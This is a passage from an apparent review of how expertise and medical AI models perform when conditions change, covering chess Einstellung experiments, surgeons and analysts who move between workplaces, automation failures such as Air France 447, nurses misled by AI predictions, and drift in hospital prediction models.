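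Other experts underestimated this effect. Twelve of them saw both solutions to the smothered-mate problem and guessed how many players would find the shorter one. They predicted that 74% of masters and 59% of candidate masters would find it, but the actual figures were 18% and 0%.

### Why the strongest players escaped

In both experiments, stronger players were less prone to the effect. On the smothered-mate board, a rating 100 points lower cut the odds of finding the short win by a factor of 3.67. All the players noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. The grandmasters did not try harder than the others, as players who failed looked for about as long as those who succeeded, typically between seven and ten seconds.

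Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the way to avoid inflexibility is more expertise, because the strongest players had met the rarer solution often enough to recall it within a few seconds. If their explanation is right, practice with the alternatives protects an expert, and more practice of the usual case does not. A grandmaster's extra experience includes many uncommon positions. In the hospital example, a million more patients from the first hospital would only have reinforced the model's reliance on the marker.

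An easier problem in the second experiment shows that the effect also occurs in non-experts. All the candidate masters found the best move even when the familiar one was available. Fewer than half of the average players did, although all of them found it when the familiar move was impossible. The effect seems to occur in people who can find the better solution but not easily, so who it affects depends on the problem.

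The last chess experiment comes closest to testing a change of conditions. Twelve specialists in one opening saw three positions from it. In the first, a pawn advance was the right plan. In the second, a bishop stood on a different square and the plan failed, as these players knew. In the third, the bishop stayed on that square but a knight had also moved, and the plan worked again. Four of the five grandmasters found it, and none of the seven weaker players did. Most of the players considered the plan and rejected it. The bishop's square had been a reliable sign that the advance was bad, and they kept trusting it after the knight's move had made it misleading.

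None of these experiments shows an expert doing worse than a weaker player on the same board. The drop of three standard deviations compares experts who faced the distraction with weaker players who did not. When Bilalić and colleagues showed the board with both wins to a number of players below candidate master, all of them missed the short one. The experts' habit still contributed to their failure, since removing the smothered mate was enough to restore their performance. But weaker players also know the smothered mate and are misled by it, so comparing experts with them cannot reveal a misapplied skill.

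### How the blocking works

One explanation comes from theories of skill learning, which hold that practice makes a response fast, almost effortless and hard to stop. In the psychologist Gordon Logan's version, a person stores a memory of each past solution, and when a similar problem appears, the first memory retrieved supplies the answer. A solution used a thousand times has left more memories, so one of them is usually retrieved first. This explains why the smothered mate comes to mind first, but it is less clear from this alone why players who know they should look further don't find anything else.

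For more direct evidence, Bilalić and colleagues recorded where candidate masters looked while working on the smothered-mate problem. The players said they were searching for a shorter win, but their eyes stayed mostly on the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. The researchers propose that a player's first idea directs attention to the parts of the board that fit it, and that what the player sees there supports the idea, while the player believes the search is open. An expert's sincere report of having considered the alternatives is therefore weak evidence that the expert did.

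*The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2013) tested 17 experts and 17 novices, who were club players without ratings. In one position, the familiar-looking move was good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. Those players kept looking at the same corner of the board, while the experts who found a better move gradually looked away from it. In three other positions, the familiar-looking move was a blunder. No expert chose it, and most novices avoided it too.

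So the effect is weaker when the first idea turns out to be bad, but experts don't always see that it is. In one of Bilalić and colleagues' positions, the familiar move led to a forced loss. Three-quarters of the international masters and grandmasters found the better move, but very few of the candidate masters did. The two studies used different positions, and the loss may have been harder to see in Bilalić and colleagues' position.

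A habit can also interfere earlier, by preventing people from learning something better. In *Competing Strategies in Categorization*, Lewandowsky, Kalish and Griffiths (2000) had volunteers learn a task in which one cue gave the right answer most of the time, while a more complicated relation between two other cues always gave it. People who saw a diagram of that relation at the start learned to use it, but those who saw it only after they had learned to rely on the single cue kept relying on that cue. The researchers attribute this to blocking, a standard finding that people learn little about other cues once one cue predicts the outcome fairly well.

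They modelled the task on an earlier study of Australian bush-fire commanders, some with more than 15 years of experience. The direction of a fire depends mainly on wind and slope. When the two favoured opposite directions, the commanders predicted that a fire they had to control would spread with the wind. But they predicted that a physically identical fire would go uphill against the wind when the researchers described it as a back burn, which firefighters light to starve the main fire of fuel. This shortcut is usually right in practice, because firefighters choose where to light back burns and most fires that they have to control follow the wind. The type of fire is a spurious feature, like the hospital marker, and the commanders relied on it despite training that emphasized the physics. Bilalić and colleagues note that one senior expert gave the right answer where the others went wrong,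 much as the grandmasters did in chess.

Evidence on diagnosticians is more limited. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a 1988 study by Alan Lesgold and others in which accuracy dipped temporarily as radiologists gained experience, apparently as they moved from recognizing patterns to reasoning about which disease would explain what they saw. Lesgold suggested that the new approach had to compete with strong older habits. This is plausible, but the study compared people at different stages of training and did not change the conditions under which they worked. Bilalić and McLeod mention that radiologists often fixate on the first abnormality in a chest X-ray and miss another that they would spot at once by itself, which is closer to the chess result. They suggest that the cause is the same as in chess, but the eye-movement evidence for that cause comes only from chess players.

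Dane (2010), in *Reconsidering the trade-off between expertise and flexibility*, offers a more general explanation. A schema is a person's organized knowledge about some kind of situation, such as what a healthy lung looks like. Dane uses *cognitive entrenchment* to mean a high level of stability in a person's schemas for a field. He argues that entrenchment depends on the task environment and on where people direct their attention, as well as on expertise, so experts can avoid becoming inflexible.

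If he is right, two people with equal experience could respond quite differently to a change, depending on how varied their work had been. The chess results fit this, since chess players constantly meet new positions under fixed rules. But the chess experiments do not test it, because none of them varied the environment while holding expertise constant.

### Changing the rules

The chess problems left the game itself unchanged, but in a 1989 study, Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge experts and novices play against a computer under altered rules. Some changes affected only how the game looked, and others affected its deeper structure, such as the bidding procedure, as Wiley (1998) notes in *Expertise as mental set*. Changes in appearance gave novices more trouble, while the deeper changes gave experts more trouble. The experts still beat the novices at the altered game.

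In another experiment, knowledgeable people did fall behind. Wiley (1997), in *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, asked 24 students to find a word that forms a phrase with each of three given words. For *plate*, *broken* and *rest*, the answer is *home*. People who know baseball think of home plate when they see *plate*, which helps them here. In a misleading version, the words were *plate*, *broken* and *shot*. *Home* fits the first two but not the third, and the answer is *glass*.

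| Share of puzzles solved | Little baseball knowledge | More baseball knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| No link to baseball | 50% | 50% |
| Baseball suggests the right answer | 40% | 38% |
| Baseball suggests a wrong answer | 40% | 15% |

The two groups did equally well on puzzles unrelated to baseball, so the difference on the misleading ones is hard to attribute to general ability. The students who knew more about baseball also gave more wrong answers related to it, on 31% of misleading puzzles against 11%, but in so small a sample that difference could be due to chance. The result rests on 60 misleading puzzles per group, of which the students who knew more about baseball solved about nine and the others about 24. The more knowledgeable students were also not experts, since Wiley required them to answer only 15 of 45 questions about baseball correctly.

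Bilalić and colleagues argue that results like these don't show experts to be inflexible, because altering the rules of bridge creates a new game in which nobody is yet an expert. Similarly, someone who knows baseball may be an expert in a baseball quiz but not in word puzzles. They make the same point about a study in which waitresses and bartenders judged the water level in a tilted glass less accurately than people with less experience of serving drinks. That study is also doubtful because a better-controlled replication found the opposite.

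The bridge results count against this argument. The experts still played the altered game better than the novices, but the deep changes hurt them more than they hurt the novices. If the experts had become beginners, they would have had no advantage over the novices and no old procedures to get in the way. Part of their skill evidently still helped them, while part of it hindered them. The objection has more force against the baseball experiment, because Wiley chose words for which knowledge of the game would suggest a wrong answer, and that knowledge brought no advantage even when it suggested the right one.

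Wiley cites a 1991 study by Marchant and colleagues in which accountants read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions. The experts were less likely than the novices to apply the new information correctly. This was a failure in the experts' own field, of the kind that concept drift causes in a model, where the facts of the case look the same but the right answer has changed. However, the study tested a single rule that the accountants had only just read, so it does not show who would have prepared the better tax return or whether the experts would have adjusted within a week.

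Wiley's review also includes an example of a skill that merely stops helping. Chess experts are known for remembering positions from real games, but when William Chase and Herbert Simon scattered the pieces at random, the experts recalled them slightly less well than novices did. The experts lost their advantage because the patterns they knew were no longer on the board. This result is close to what we would expect for a lost skill, based on the tests described earlier.

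### Losing more than novices and doing worse than novices

There is good evidence that experts can lose more than novices when a change makes their habits wrong. The deep changes to bridge affected experts more, and in Wiley's puzzles the knowledgeable students scored 35 percentage points lower than on neutral puzzles, while the others scored 10 points lower. Part of this difference arises because someone who could never find the three-move mate cannot do worse when a distraction appears. The best chess players are a partial exception, since they lost little or nothing on most of the problems.

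There is much less evidence that experts end up doing worse than novices. It comes from the last of the water-jug problems, the misleading word puzzles and the questions about disqualified tax deductions, all of which researchers designed so that a particular habit would give the wrong answer. Experts stayed ahead of novices in bridge, a whole game in which much of what they knew presumably still applied.

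The same distinction applies to AI systems, including the language models that researchers have tested with similar trick problems. After conditions change, a diagnostic model can lose far more accuracy than a simple rule and still be the better choice for patients if it remains more accurate than the rule. The size of the drop alone doesn't show whether it does.

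## Field studies of professionals and operators in changed conditions

In those experiments, psychologists chose problems on which a familiar method would fail. At work, conditions change when a surgeon operates at a second hospital, an analyst joins another bank, or an autopilot disconnects. Studies of such changes can show how much of a person's skill depends on the surroundings, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because people often choose the change themselves.

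### Surgeons who work at more than one hospital

In the 1990s, many heart surgeons in Pennsylvania worked as contractors and operated at several hospitals within the same few months. The anaesthetists, nurses and technicians who worked with them usually worked for only one. *The Effect of Organizational Context on Individual Performance* (Huckman and Pisano, 2003) used this arrangement to test whether the practice a surgeon gets at one hospital helps patients at another.

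Their data cover all of the more than 38,000 coronary bypass operations performed in the state in 1994 and 1995, by 203 surgeons at 43 hospitals. In an average quarter, about 30% of the surgeons operated at two or more hospitals, so the same surgeon's results at different hospitals can be compared at the same stage of a career. This largely avoids a problem in studies of people who change jobs, which have to separate the effect of the move from the effect of growing experience.

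A few surgeons had very different results at different hospitals. In 1995, one surgeon lost 1 of 143 patients (0.7%) at one hospital and 5 of 74 (6.8%) at another. Adjusted for how ill the patients were, the rates were 0.7% and 3.6%. But these rates are based on only six deaths, and Huckman and Pisano picked such examples for their contrast.

The main regression estimated the log-odds of a patient dying in hospital. Its inputs included the patient's condition, the recent death rates of the surgeon and the hospital, and the number of bypass operations the surgeon had done in the previous quarter, counted separately for that hospital and elsewhere. Each additional operation at the same hospital lowered the estimated log-odds by 0.0106, and each one elsewhere lowered them by 0.0003. Ten more operations at the same hospital were therefore associated with 10% lower odds of death (e^(−0.106) ≈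 0.90), while ten more elsewhere made almost no difference.

The estimate for operations elsewhere is imprecise. Given its standard error of 0.0049, the plausible effect of ten such operations ranges from a 9% decrease in the odds to a 10% increase, so some benefit may carry over. The difference between the two effects is better established, at a significance level of 3%.

This looks like a lost skill rather than a misapplied one. Suppose two surgeons each did ten operations at a hospital last quarter, and one of them did another thirty elsewhere. The regression predicts almost the same death rate for both at that hospital, so the extra practice gives no advantage there. If the busier surgeon were misapplying habits from the other hospital, the predicted death rate would be higher, and there is no clear sign of that. The finding concerns only the benefit of recent practice. Nothing in the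 data suggests that the surgeons' years of training stopped helping when they moved between hospitals.

Huckman and Pisano consider two explanations for the benefit of local practice. A surgeon may work better with a familiar team and equipment, or a surgeon who brings a hospital many patients may have enough influence to get its best nurses and anaesthetists. To separate these, they added each surgeon's share of the hospital's bypass operations to their analysis as a measure of influence. The benefit of local practice shrank by about a fifth but remained significant. However, the gap between the benefits of local and outside practice was then significant only at the 13% level, so influence may explain part of the result.

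Other studies of heart procedures support the role of familiarity. Chen (2020), in *Team-Specific Human Capital and Team Performance*, used US Medicare claims to measure how much the doctor performing a procedure had previously worked with the doctors who cared for the patient afterwards. A one-standard-deviation increase in this shared experience reduced deaths within 30 days by 10 to 13%. *Accumulating a Portfolio of Experience* followed 71 surgeons for ten years after a new operation was introduced. Practice in that operation improved their results more than practice in related ones, but the benefit was also more specific to the hospital where they had practised.

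Surgeons choose where to operate and on whom, which weakens all such comparisons. They may take harder cases to one hospital for reasons the records don't capture. Referring doctors may also send more patients to a surgeon and hospital that already do well together, so good results would be causing the high volume. Huckman and Pisano used the previous quarter's volume to reduce this problem, but a good reputation lasts longer than three months. If the effect is causal, it is modest. Huckman and Pisano estimate that moving about 1,400 patients a year to their surgeon's main hospital would prevent roughly 12 of the state's 598 annual deaths after bypass surgery.

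### Star analysts who change firms

Security analysts study companies and advise investors on their shares. The work seems portable, since an analyst who changes banks can follow the same companies. *Can They Take It With Them?* (Groysberg, Lee and Nanda, 2008) tested this with star analysts, the most highly regarded in the profession. An earlier version (Groysberg and Nanda, 2004) reported similar results for analysts at investment banks between 1988 and 1996.

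Stars who changed employers did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. Its size and duration depended on the kind of move.

| Kind of move | What happened to performance |
|---|---|
| To a firm with weaker capabilities | Among the most pronounced declines |
| Alone, without colleagues | Among the most pronounced declines |
| To a firm with equivalent capabilities | A decline that lasted two years |
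| To a firm with better capabilities | No significant decline |
| Together with other team members | No significant decline |

Moving may not explain all of the decline in star analysts' performance. Analysts become stars after an exceptional run, part of which may have been luck, so they would probably decline somewhat even if they stayed. But this cannot easily explain why analysts who took their teams with them kept up their performance, since they should have declined for the same reason.

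The analysts chose whether to move, which is a more serious problem. In related research on the same period, Groysberg and Nanda found that stars were less likely than other analysts to move to another firm, so the stars who did move may have been unusual. An analyst who has just had a good year but expects a bad one has a reason to accept an offer before their results get worse. Strong banks may also hire analysts who are still improving, which would hide any drop in performance caused by moving to a stronger bank.

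If the pattern is causal, the analysts' skill worked only with the right support, which they lost when they changed firms. There is no evidence that they became worse than ordinary analysts at their new firms, as they probably would have if their old habits were misleading them. Colleagues and the firm also contributed to a star's record. Similarly, a diagnostic model's good record at one hospital may depend partly on technicians who retake every blurred scan.

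### Specialists outside their specialty

A specialist doctor's conditions can change from one patient to the next. Hashem, Chi and Friedman (2003), in *Medical errors as a result of specialization*, gave four cases each to 32 board-certified doctors from four subspecialties of internal medicine and had them reason aloud. The doctors considered more diagnoses within their own field than outside it, and gave the diagnoses within their field higher probabilities. The researchers concluded that specialists tend to "pull" cases towards their own specialty.

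A specialist can acquire this bias by learning correctly from the patients in one clinic. Suppose 60% of the breathless patients referred to a heart clinic have heart failure, but only 20% of those in an emergency department do, and that a sign is three times as common in patients with heart failure as in the others. In the clinic, the sign raises the odds of heart failure from 1.5 to 4.5, a probability of 82%. In the emergency department, it raises them from 0.25 to 0.75, or 43%. A cardiologist who assumes the clinic's rate of heart failure when assessing an emergency patient will estimate a probability almost twice the correct one. A model would make the same error after a similar target drift.

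Unlike the surgeons' results, this suggests a misapplied skill, although the experiment does not fully establish it. Specialists know more about the diseases in their field, so listing more of them need not be a mistake, and the experiment compared doctors across fields rather than with less specialized colleagues. *The gaps in specialists' diagnoses*, an article in the *Medical Journal of Australia*, cites evidence that specialists working outside their area diagnose less efficiently and provide lower-quality care than generalists, even after adjustment for how ill the patients are. But generalists have had long practice with a wider mix of patients, so this evidence supports varied experience over narrow experience and does little to show whether less training would be better.

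A change in how doctors receive information can matter as much as a change of patient. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a 2004 experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin conditions from photographs, from written lists of the features visible in them, or from a list followed by the photograph. Residents, the least experienced group, became more accurate when they read the list first. Family doctors and dermatologists became less accurate, although every listed feature was present in the photograph. This decline alone does not mean they did worse than the residents. The experienced doctors apparently had a routine for finding the relevant features by eye, and the list interfered with it by giving irrelevant features equal prominence.

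### When professional intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions without comparing options, while his fellow psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they nevertheless agree on two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, which are signs that help predict what happens next. The person must also have had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, which takes practice and good feedback.

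Some bedside diagnosis meets both conditions. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in neonatal intensive care who could recognize life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how, but researchers identified the cues by asking them about particular cases. Some of the cues had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the findings. An infected infant soon develops obvious symptoms, so a nurse quickly learns whether a suspicion was right. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who arrived from an adult ward and trusted the adult signs would presumably be misled.

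Doctors get worse feedback on other diagnoses. A doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never find out. Feedback can even reinforce a mistake. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed that patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid, but he was infecting them himself by examining their tongues by hand without washing between patients. In a 1992 review of professions, James Shanteau listed physicians and nurses among both the experts who perform well and those who perform poorly, depending on the task. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill *fractionated expertise* and believe it is the rule in professional work.

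Stock picking fails the first condition. Kahneman and Klein argue that if public information could predict how well a share would do, the price would already reflect it. Stock pickers get fast and exact feedback from prices every day, but no one can learn to read cues that don't exist. A run of good picks may therefore be luck rather than skill. The argument doesn't cover traders who know something others don't. Analysts may also be good at other parts of their job, such as understanding the airline industry, even if they can't predict which airline's shares will rise.

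A person can meet both conditions for years and then suddenly stop meeting the first. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose structural supports had unexpectedly lost their heat shielding. The warning signs of collapse they had learned in other buildings might not have applied there. Klein regards the ability to notice that a situation is abnormal as a mark of real expertise, but he and Kahneman agree that people have no inner signal that separates a skilled intuition from a mistaken one. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and remained convinced that he could predict their performance, even though the training school's results showed that his assessments had almost no value. The lack of such a signal is a problem for any plan that relies on a person to notice that a machine has gone wrong.

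### People as backup for automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a problem with relying on people to back up automated systems. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to operators, who must also watch the machine and take over when it fails, usually in abnormal and difficult circumstances. But people lose manual skills they seldom use, and they cannot watch a display attentively for long when little happens on it. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice on the job.

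A surgeon who performs worse at an unfamiliar hospital still has the skill and can use it again at their main hospital the next day. An operator whose skill has faded, however, would do badly even if the old conditions returned, and would need to practise again.

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board. This account of its crash comes from the 2012 final report of the BEA, France's air accident investigation agency. Early on 1 June, the Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, leaving two co-pilots in the cockpit. Ice crystals then probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became inconsistent. The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic thrust control did too. The flight controls also switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall, in which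 the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift.

The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Although valid airspeed readings returned within about a minute, he kept pulling back. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. By the time the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, the aircraft had stalled and was falling. The measured airspeed then fell so low that the computers treated the sensor readings as invalid and silenced the warning. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

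The accident matches Bainbridge's description closely, since the automation handed over control when the instruments were least reliable. It is weaker evidence that automation had eroded the pilots' skill. The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly by hand or follow the unreliable-airspeed procedure at high altitude, so they may never have had the necessary skill.

One crash also cannot show how often crews fail in this situation. Investigators examine an accident in detail because it ended badly, whereas a crew that handles the same fault well may produce only a short report. Other Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude before 2009 and continued safely. To estimate how well people perform as backup, researchers need both cases in which the automation works and cases in which it fails.

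### Nurses with accurate and misleading AI predictions

In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) studied an AI tool that warns of deteriorating patients. They used Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform with a system across cases where it does well, moderately and badly. They also describe the experiment in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

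In the study, 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 1 to 10. They worked with no AI, with a predicted probability that the patient would need emergency attention, with AI annotations on the patient's vital signs, or with both. They performed well if they rated their concern high for the patients who had become emergencies and low for the others.

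Participants did 53% to 67% better with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. These percentages are relative to how well participants separated the two kinds of patient without AI, so a drop of 100% means they didn't separate them at all. In the invented example below, a nurse without AI gives emergencies an average rating of 7 and other patients 4.

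| | Change in performance | Gap between the ratings in the example |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 3.0 |
| Most accurate predictions | +53% to +67% | 4.6 to 5.0 |
| Most misleading predictions | −96% to −120% | 0.1 to −0.6 |

A negative gap means that the nurse worries more about patients who are safe than about those who are not. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect than the prediction, and they made little difference when participants also saw the prediction.

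Misleading predictions led participants in the experiment to misjudge even cases that they found easy without the algorithm. The algorithm had trouble with some of these cases, so combining the two should have worked well. Suppose a model misses 10 of every 100 emergencies and nurses working alone miss 20. If their mistakes were unrelated, a nurse would catch eight of the model's ten misses. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants did not reliably recognize when a prediction was wrong. The researchers do not attribute this to laziness or a deliberate decision to leave the judgement to the AI.

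This is stronger evidence of harm than a fall in performance alone, because people without the tool did better on the same kind of case. The participants had the skill to judge those patients, and seeing the prediction kept them from using it. But most were students, who may be easier to influence than experienced nurses, and they worked from records without seeing a patient. However, the researchers add that, across studies, neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from an AI's mistakes.

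Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it misleads. At the midpoint of each range, a good prediction improves performance by 60% and a misleading one reduces it by 108%. If every prediction were either good or misleading, a tool that misled users in 5% of cases would still improve average performance by about 52%, but one that misled them in more than about 36% of cases would reduce it. A hospital could therefore measure a large benefit at first and see it disappear after a new laboratory kit or a different mix of patients made the predictions worse, even if its nurses were just as skilled.

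## Retrospective tests of medical models across hospitals and years

The nursing experiment measured how people perform with a model, but most external validations of medical models test the model alone. Researchers run the model on stored records without training it further. The records already contain the outcomes, so researchers can score thousands of predictions at once and compare the result with the model's score in the setting where it was developed.

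No doctor saw these predictions, so they cannot have changed the treatment or the outcome. This makes them easy to score, but researchers cannot know whether a doctor would have ignored a wrong prediction, acted on it or caught the mistake. Finding out requires studies of systems in daily use, such as the Epic Sepsis Model.

A lower score may also mean that the model is out of date or that the new patients are harder for any model to predict. To find out which, researchers can train a second model on the new kind of patient and test both models on the same cases. If the second model also scores poorly, the patients are probably harder to predict. If it does much better, the first model is out of date, although the comparison does not show which change made it so.

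### Chest X-rays that revealed the hospital

In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34% of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images. A network trained on both collections had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

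Much of the higher figure could have come from the model recognizing the hospital. Another network correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of images from the two places. Rating every Mount Sinai image as riskier than every NIH image, without considering the lungs, would have given an AUROC of 0.861.

Zech and colleagues then varied this cue on purpose by building training sets in which pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one as at the other. With the tenfold difference, the networks did better on new images from the same two hospitals, but not on images from Indiana. The extra accuracy came from a spurious feature, much like the hospital marker in the theoretical example.

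In 2021, Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee found the same problem in networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays. Developers had often taken the positive images from one collection and the negative ones from another, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. The networks relied partly on text markers near the edge of the image and on the patient's position, and they did much worse on images from new hospitals.

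In 2024, Yuzhe Yang and colleagues found that removing a shortcut in one setting doesn't guarantee good results in another. They studied models for six collections of chest X-rays, along with skin and eye images. The models used signs of patients' demographic characteristics as shortcuts. Correcting for this made error rates more similar across demographic groups on data like the training data, but the benefit often disappeared on data from elsewhere.

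### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Shortcuts are harder to see in a model that uses hospital records because there is no picture to inspect. Subasri and colleagues looked for shifts in the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medicine wards at seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and 2020. Every 24 hours, their model estimated whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. It used 91 inputs, including laboratory results, blood transfusions and imaging reports.

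Checking each of the 91 inputs separately would raise many alarms about inputs that hardly affect the predictions, so the two-step detector uses only the model's outputs and needs no data on outcomes.

First, the model scores a sample of old patients and a sample of new ones, which reduces each patient's record to a predicted risk. Second, a statistical test called *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares the two sets of outputs. It pairs them up and calculates the average similarity within the old group, within the new group and between the groups:

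MMD² = similarity within old + similarity within new − 2 × similarity between old and new

In a simple example, two patients have a similarity of 1 if the model puts both at low risk or both at high risk, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the model puts 10% of old patients and 30% of new ones at high risk. The average similarity is 0.82 within the old group, 0.58 within the new group and 0.66 between them, so MMD² is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. If 10% of the new patients were at high risk too, all three averages would be 0.82 and MMD² would be zero. The detector reports a shift if a discrepancy this large would occur by chance alone less than 5% of the time.

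The detector doesn't use outcomes, so, like other monitoring of this kind, it cannot show whether predictions have become worse. Subasri and colleagues therefore used the recorded outcomes to check how the shifts they detected affected predictions.

Models trained at the five academic hospitals transferred to the two community hospitals, but models trained at the community hospitals did not transfer to the academic ones. When a community-trained model was applied at the academic hospitals, its AUROC fell by 0.05 for patients aged 65 or older. For younger patients, its AUROC rose by 0.07, but its area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) fell by 0.26.

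The *AUPRC* is roughly the share of a model's flags that are correct, averaged over thresholds from strict to lenient. Random guessing scores about the frequency of the outcome, so if 5% of patients die, it scores about 0.05. Unlike the AUROC, the AUPRC usually falls when the outcome becomes rarer. The mixed result for younger patients may therefore partly reflect different death rates among them at the two types of hospital.

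Subasri and colleagues suggest that the hospital types differ because community hospitals admit more people from nursing homes. In their data, these patients made up about 1.8 times as large a share of admissions at community hospitals as at academic ones. This explains why a model might fail to transfer, but not why it fails in only one direction. Part of the reason may be that the academic models learned from more varied data, since they were trained on more hospitals and more than twice as many admissions.

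Other shifts began when doctors at one hospital started ordering two blood tests less often, one in about 2015 and the other in about 2018. The tests measure BNP, a hormone that the heart releases under strain, and D-dimer, a fragment left behind when blood clots dissolve. Model performance fell much more for some groups of patients than for others.

| Main diagnosis | Test that became rarer | Change in AUROC | Change in AUPRC |
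|---|---|---|---|
| Nervous system disease | BNP | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Mental and neurodevelopmental disorders | BNP | −0.23 | −0.19 |
| Digestive disease | D-dimer | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Respiratory disease | Both | −0.12 | −0.26 |
| Tumours | D-dimer | −0.11 | −0.22 |
| Circulatory disease | D-dimer | −0.09 | −0.22 |

These are large drops, but it isn't clear that the missing tests caused them. BNP has no obvious connection with most nervous system diseases, so something else may have changed at the hospital in the same period. Chance may also have contributed, because a single diagnosis group at one hospital can be small. The paper's margins of error reflect differences between training runs with different random starting points, not the chance variation that comes from having few patients.

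The detector found no shift after a change that sounds more serious. In February 2015, two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Clalit noticed its new LDH kit by monitoring inputs, but this detector monitors outputs, which may barely change when only one of 91 inputs does. The result doesn't show that the predictions remained as good for heart patients.

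The detector also found no shift when it compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier years. But when Subasri and colleagues moved a 14-day window through the records, they found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown.

### The same hospital several years later

A model can also become outdated at the hospital where it was trained. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained neural networks on intensive-care patients admitted to a Boston hospital between 2008 and 2010. They then tested the networks on patients from later periods, the last being 2017–2019.

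Four hours after admission, the networks predicted whether a patient would die within a week, stay more than three further days, need a ventilator within a day or develop sepsis within a week. Predictions of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, deteriorated most, with AUROC falling by 0.090. Predictions of long stays also got worse, while those of death and ventilation changed less.

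To help doctors interpret the drop, Guo and colleagues calculated what it would mean for 100 patients, 11 of whom develop sepsis, if staff acted on every predicted risk above 10%.

| Training years | Test years | Sepsis cases missed, out of 11 | False alarms among the other 89 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2010 | 2008–2010 | 4 | 25 |
| 2008–2010 | 2017–2019 | 5 | 32 |
| 2008–2016 | 2017–2019 | 3 | 29 |
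| 2017–2019 | 2017–2019 | 4 | 23 |

A doctor who trusted the original test would have expected the results in the first row but got those in the second, with one more missed case and seven more false alarms. The last row shows that networks trained on recent patients did about as well as the old networks had on patients from their own period. This indicates that the later patients were not much harder to predict and that the old networks were out of date. The study did not compare the networks with a simple rule, so it is unclear whether the patterns they had learned had become misleading or had just stopped helping.

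The pandemic brought a more sudden change. Kagerbauer, Ulm and colleagues (2024), in *Susceptibility of AutoML mortality prediction algorithms to model drift*, trained 269 models to predict death after an operation, using 102,666 surgical cases from 2014 to 2019 at a German university hospital. They tested the models on patients from January to March 2020 and again on those from April and May, when hospitals were postponing planned operations.

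Between the two tests, the mean AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.87 and the mean AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.07. About 1% of patients died in both periods, so a change in the death rate cannot explain the drop in AUPRC. AUPRC fell proportionally more than AUROC because deaths were rare. Among 1,000 patients with ten deaths, a model with an AUROC of 0.92 ranks an average of 79 survivors as higher risk than each patient who dies. At 0.87, the average is 129. The increase is small relative to the 990 survivors, but it matters a great deal to a hospital that can closely monitor only its 50 riskiest patients.

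Kagerbauer and colleagues attribute the deterioration to both covariate shift and concept drift. The covariate shift is clear, since patients during the pandemic were older, had seen more specialists before surgery and included a larger share of obstetric cases. The evidence for concept drift is weaker. The best deep-learning model before the pandemic relied mainly on codes for the type of operation, while the best one during it relied on other inputs, such as laboratory values. But only 22 patients died in the pandemic test, so the difference in which model ranked first may be due to chance.

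The small number of deaths also makes the size of the drop uncertain. Nearly all the models performed worse, but they were all tested on the same 22 deaths, so testing 269 models provides much less evidence than testing one model on 269 groups of patients. The paper's significance tests compare models and do not account for this.

The researchers had also tried to make the models more robust in advance by giving recent cases more weight, training on only the last six months of 2019, or putting the numerical inputs on a common scale. None of these methods prevented the drop. This is unsurprising for the first two, because even the most recent training data predated the pandemic.

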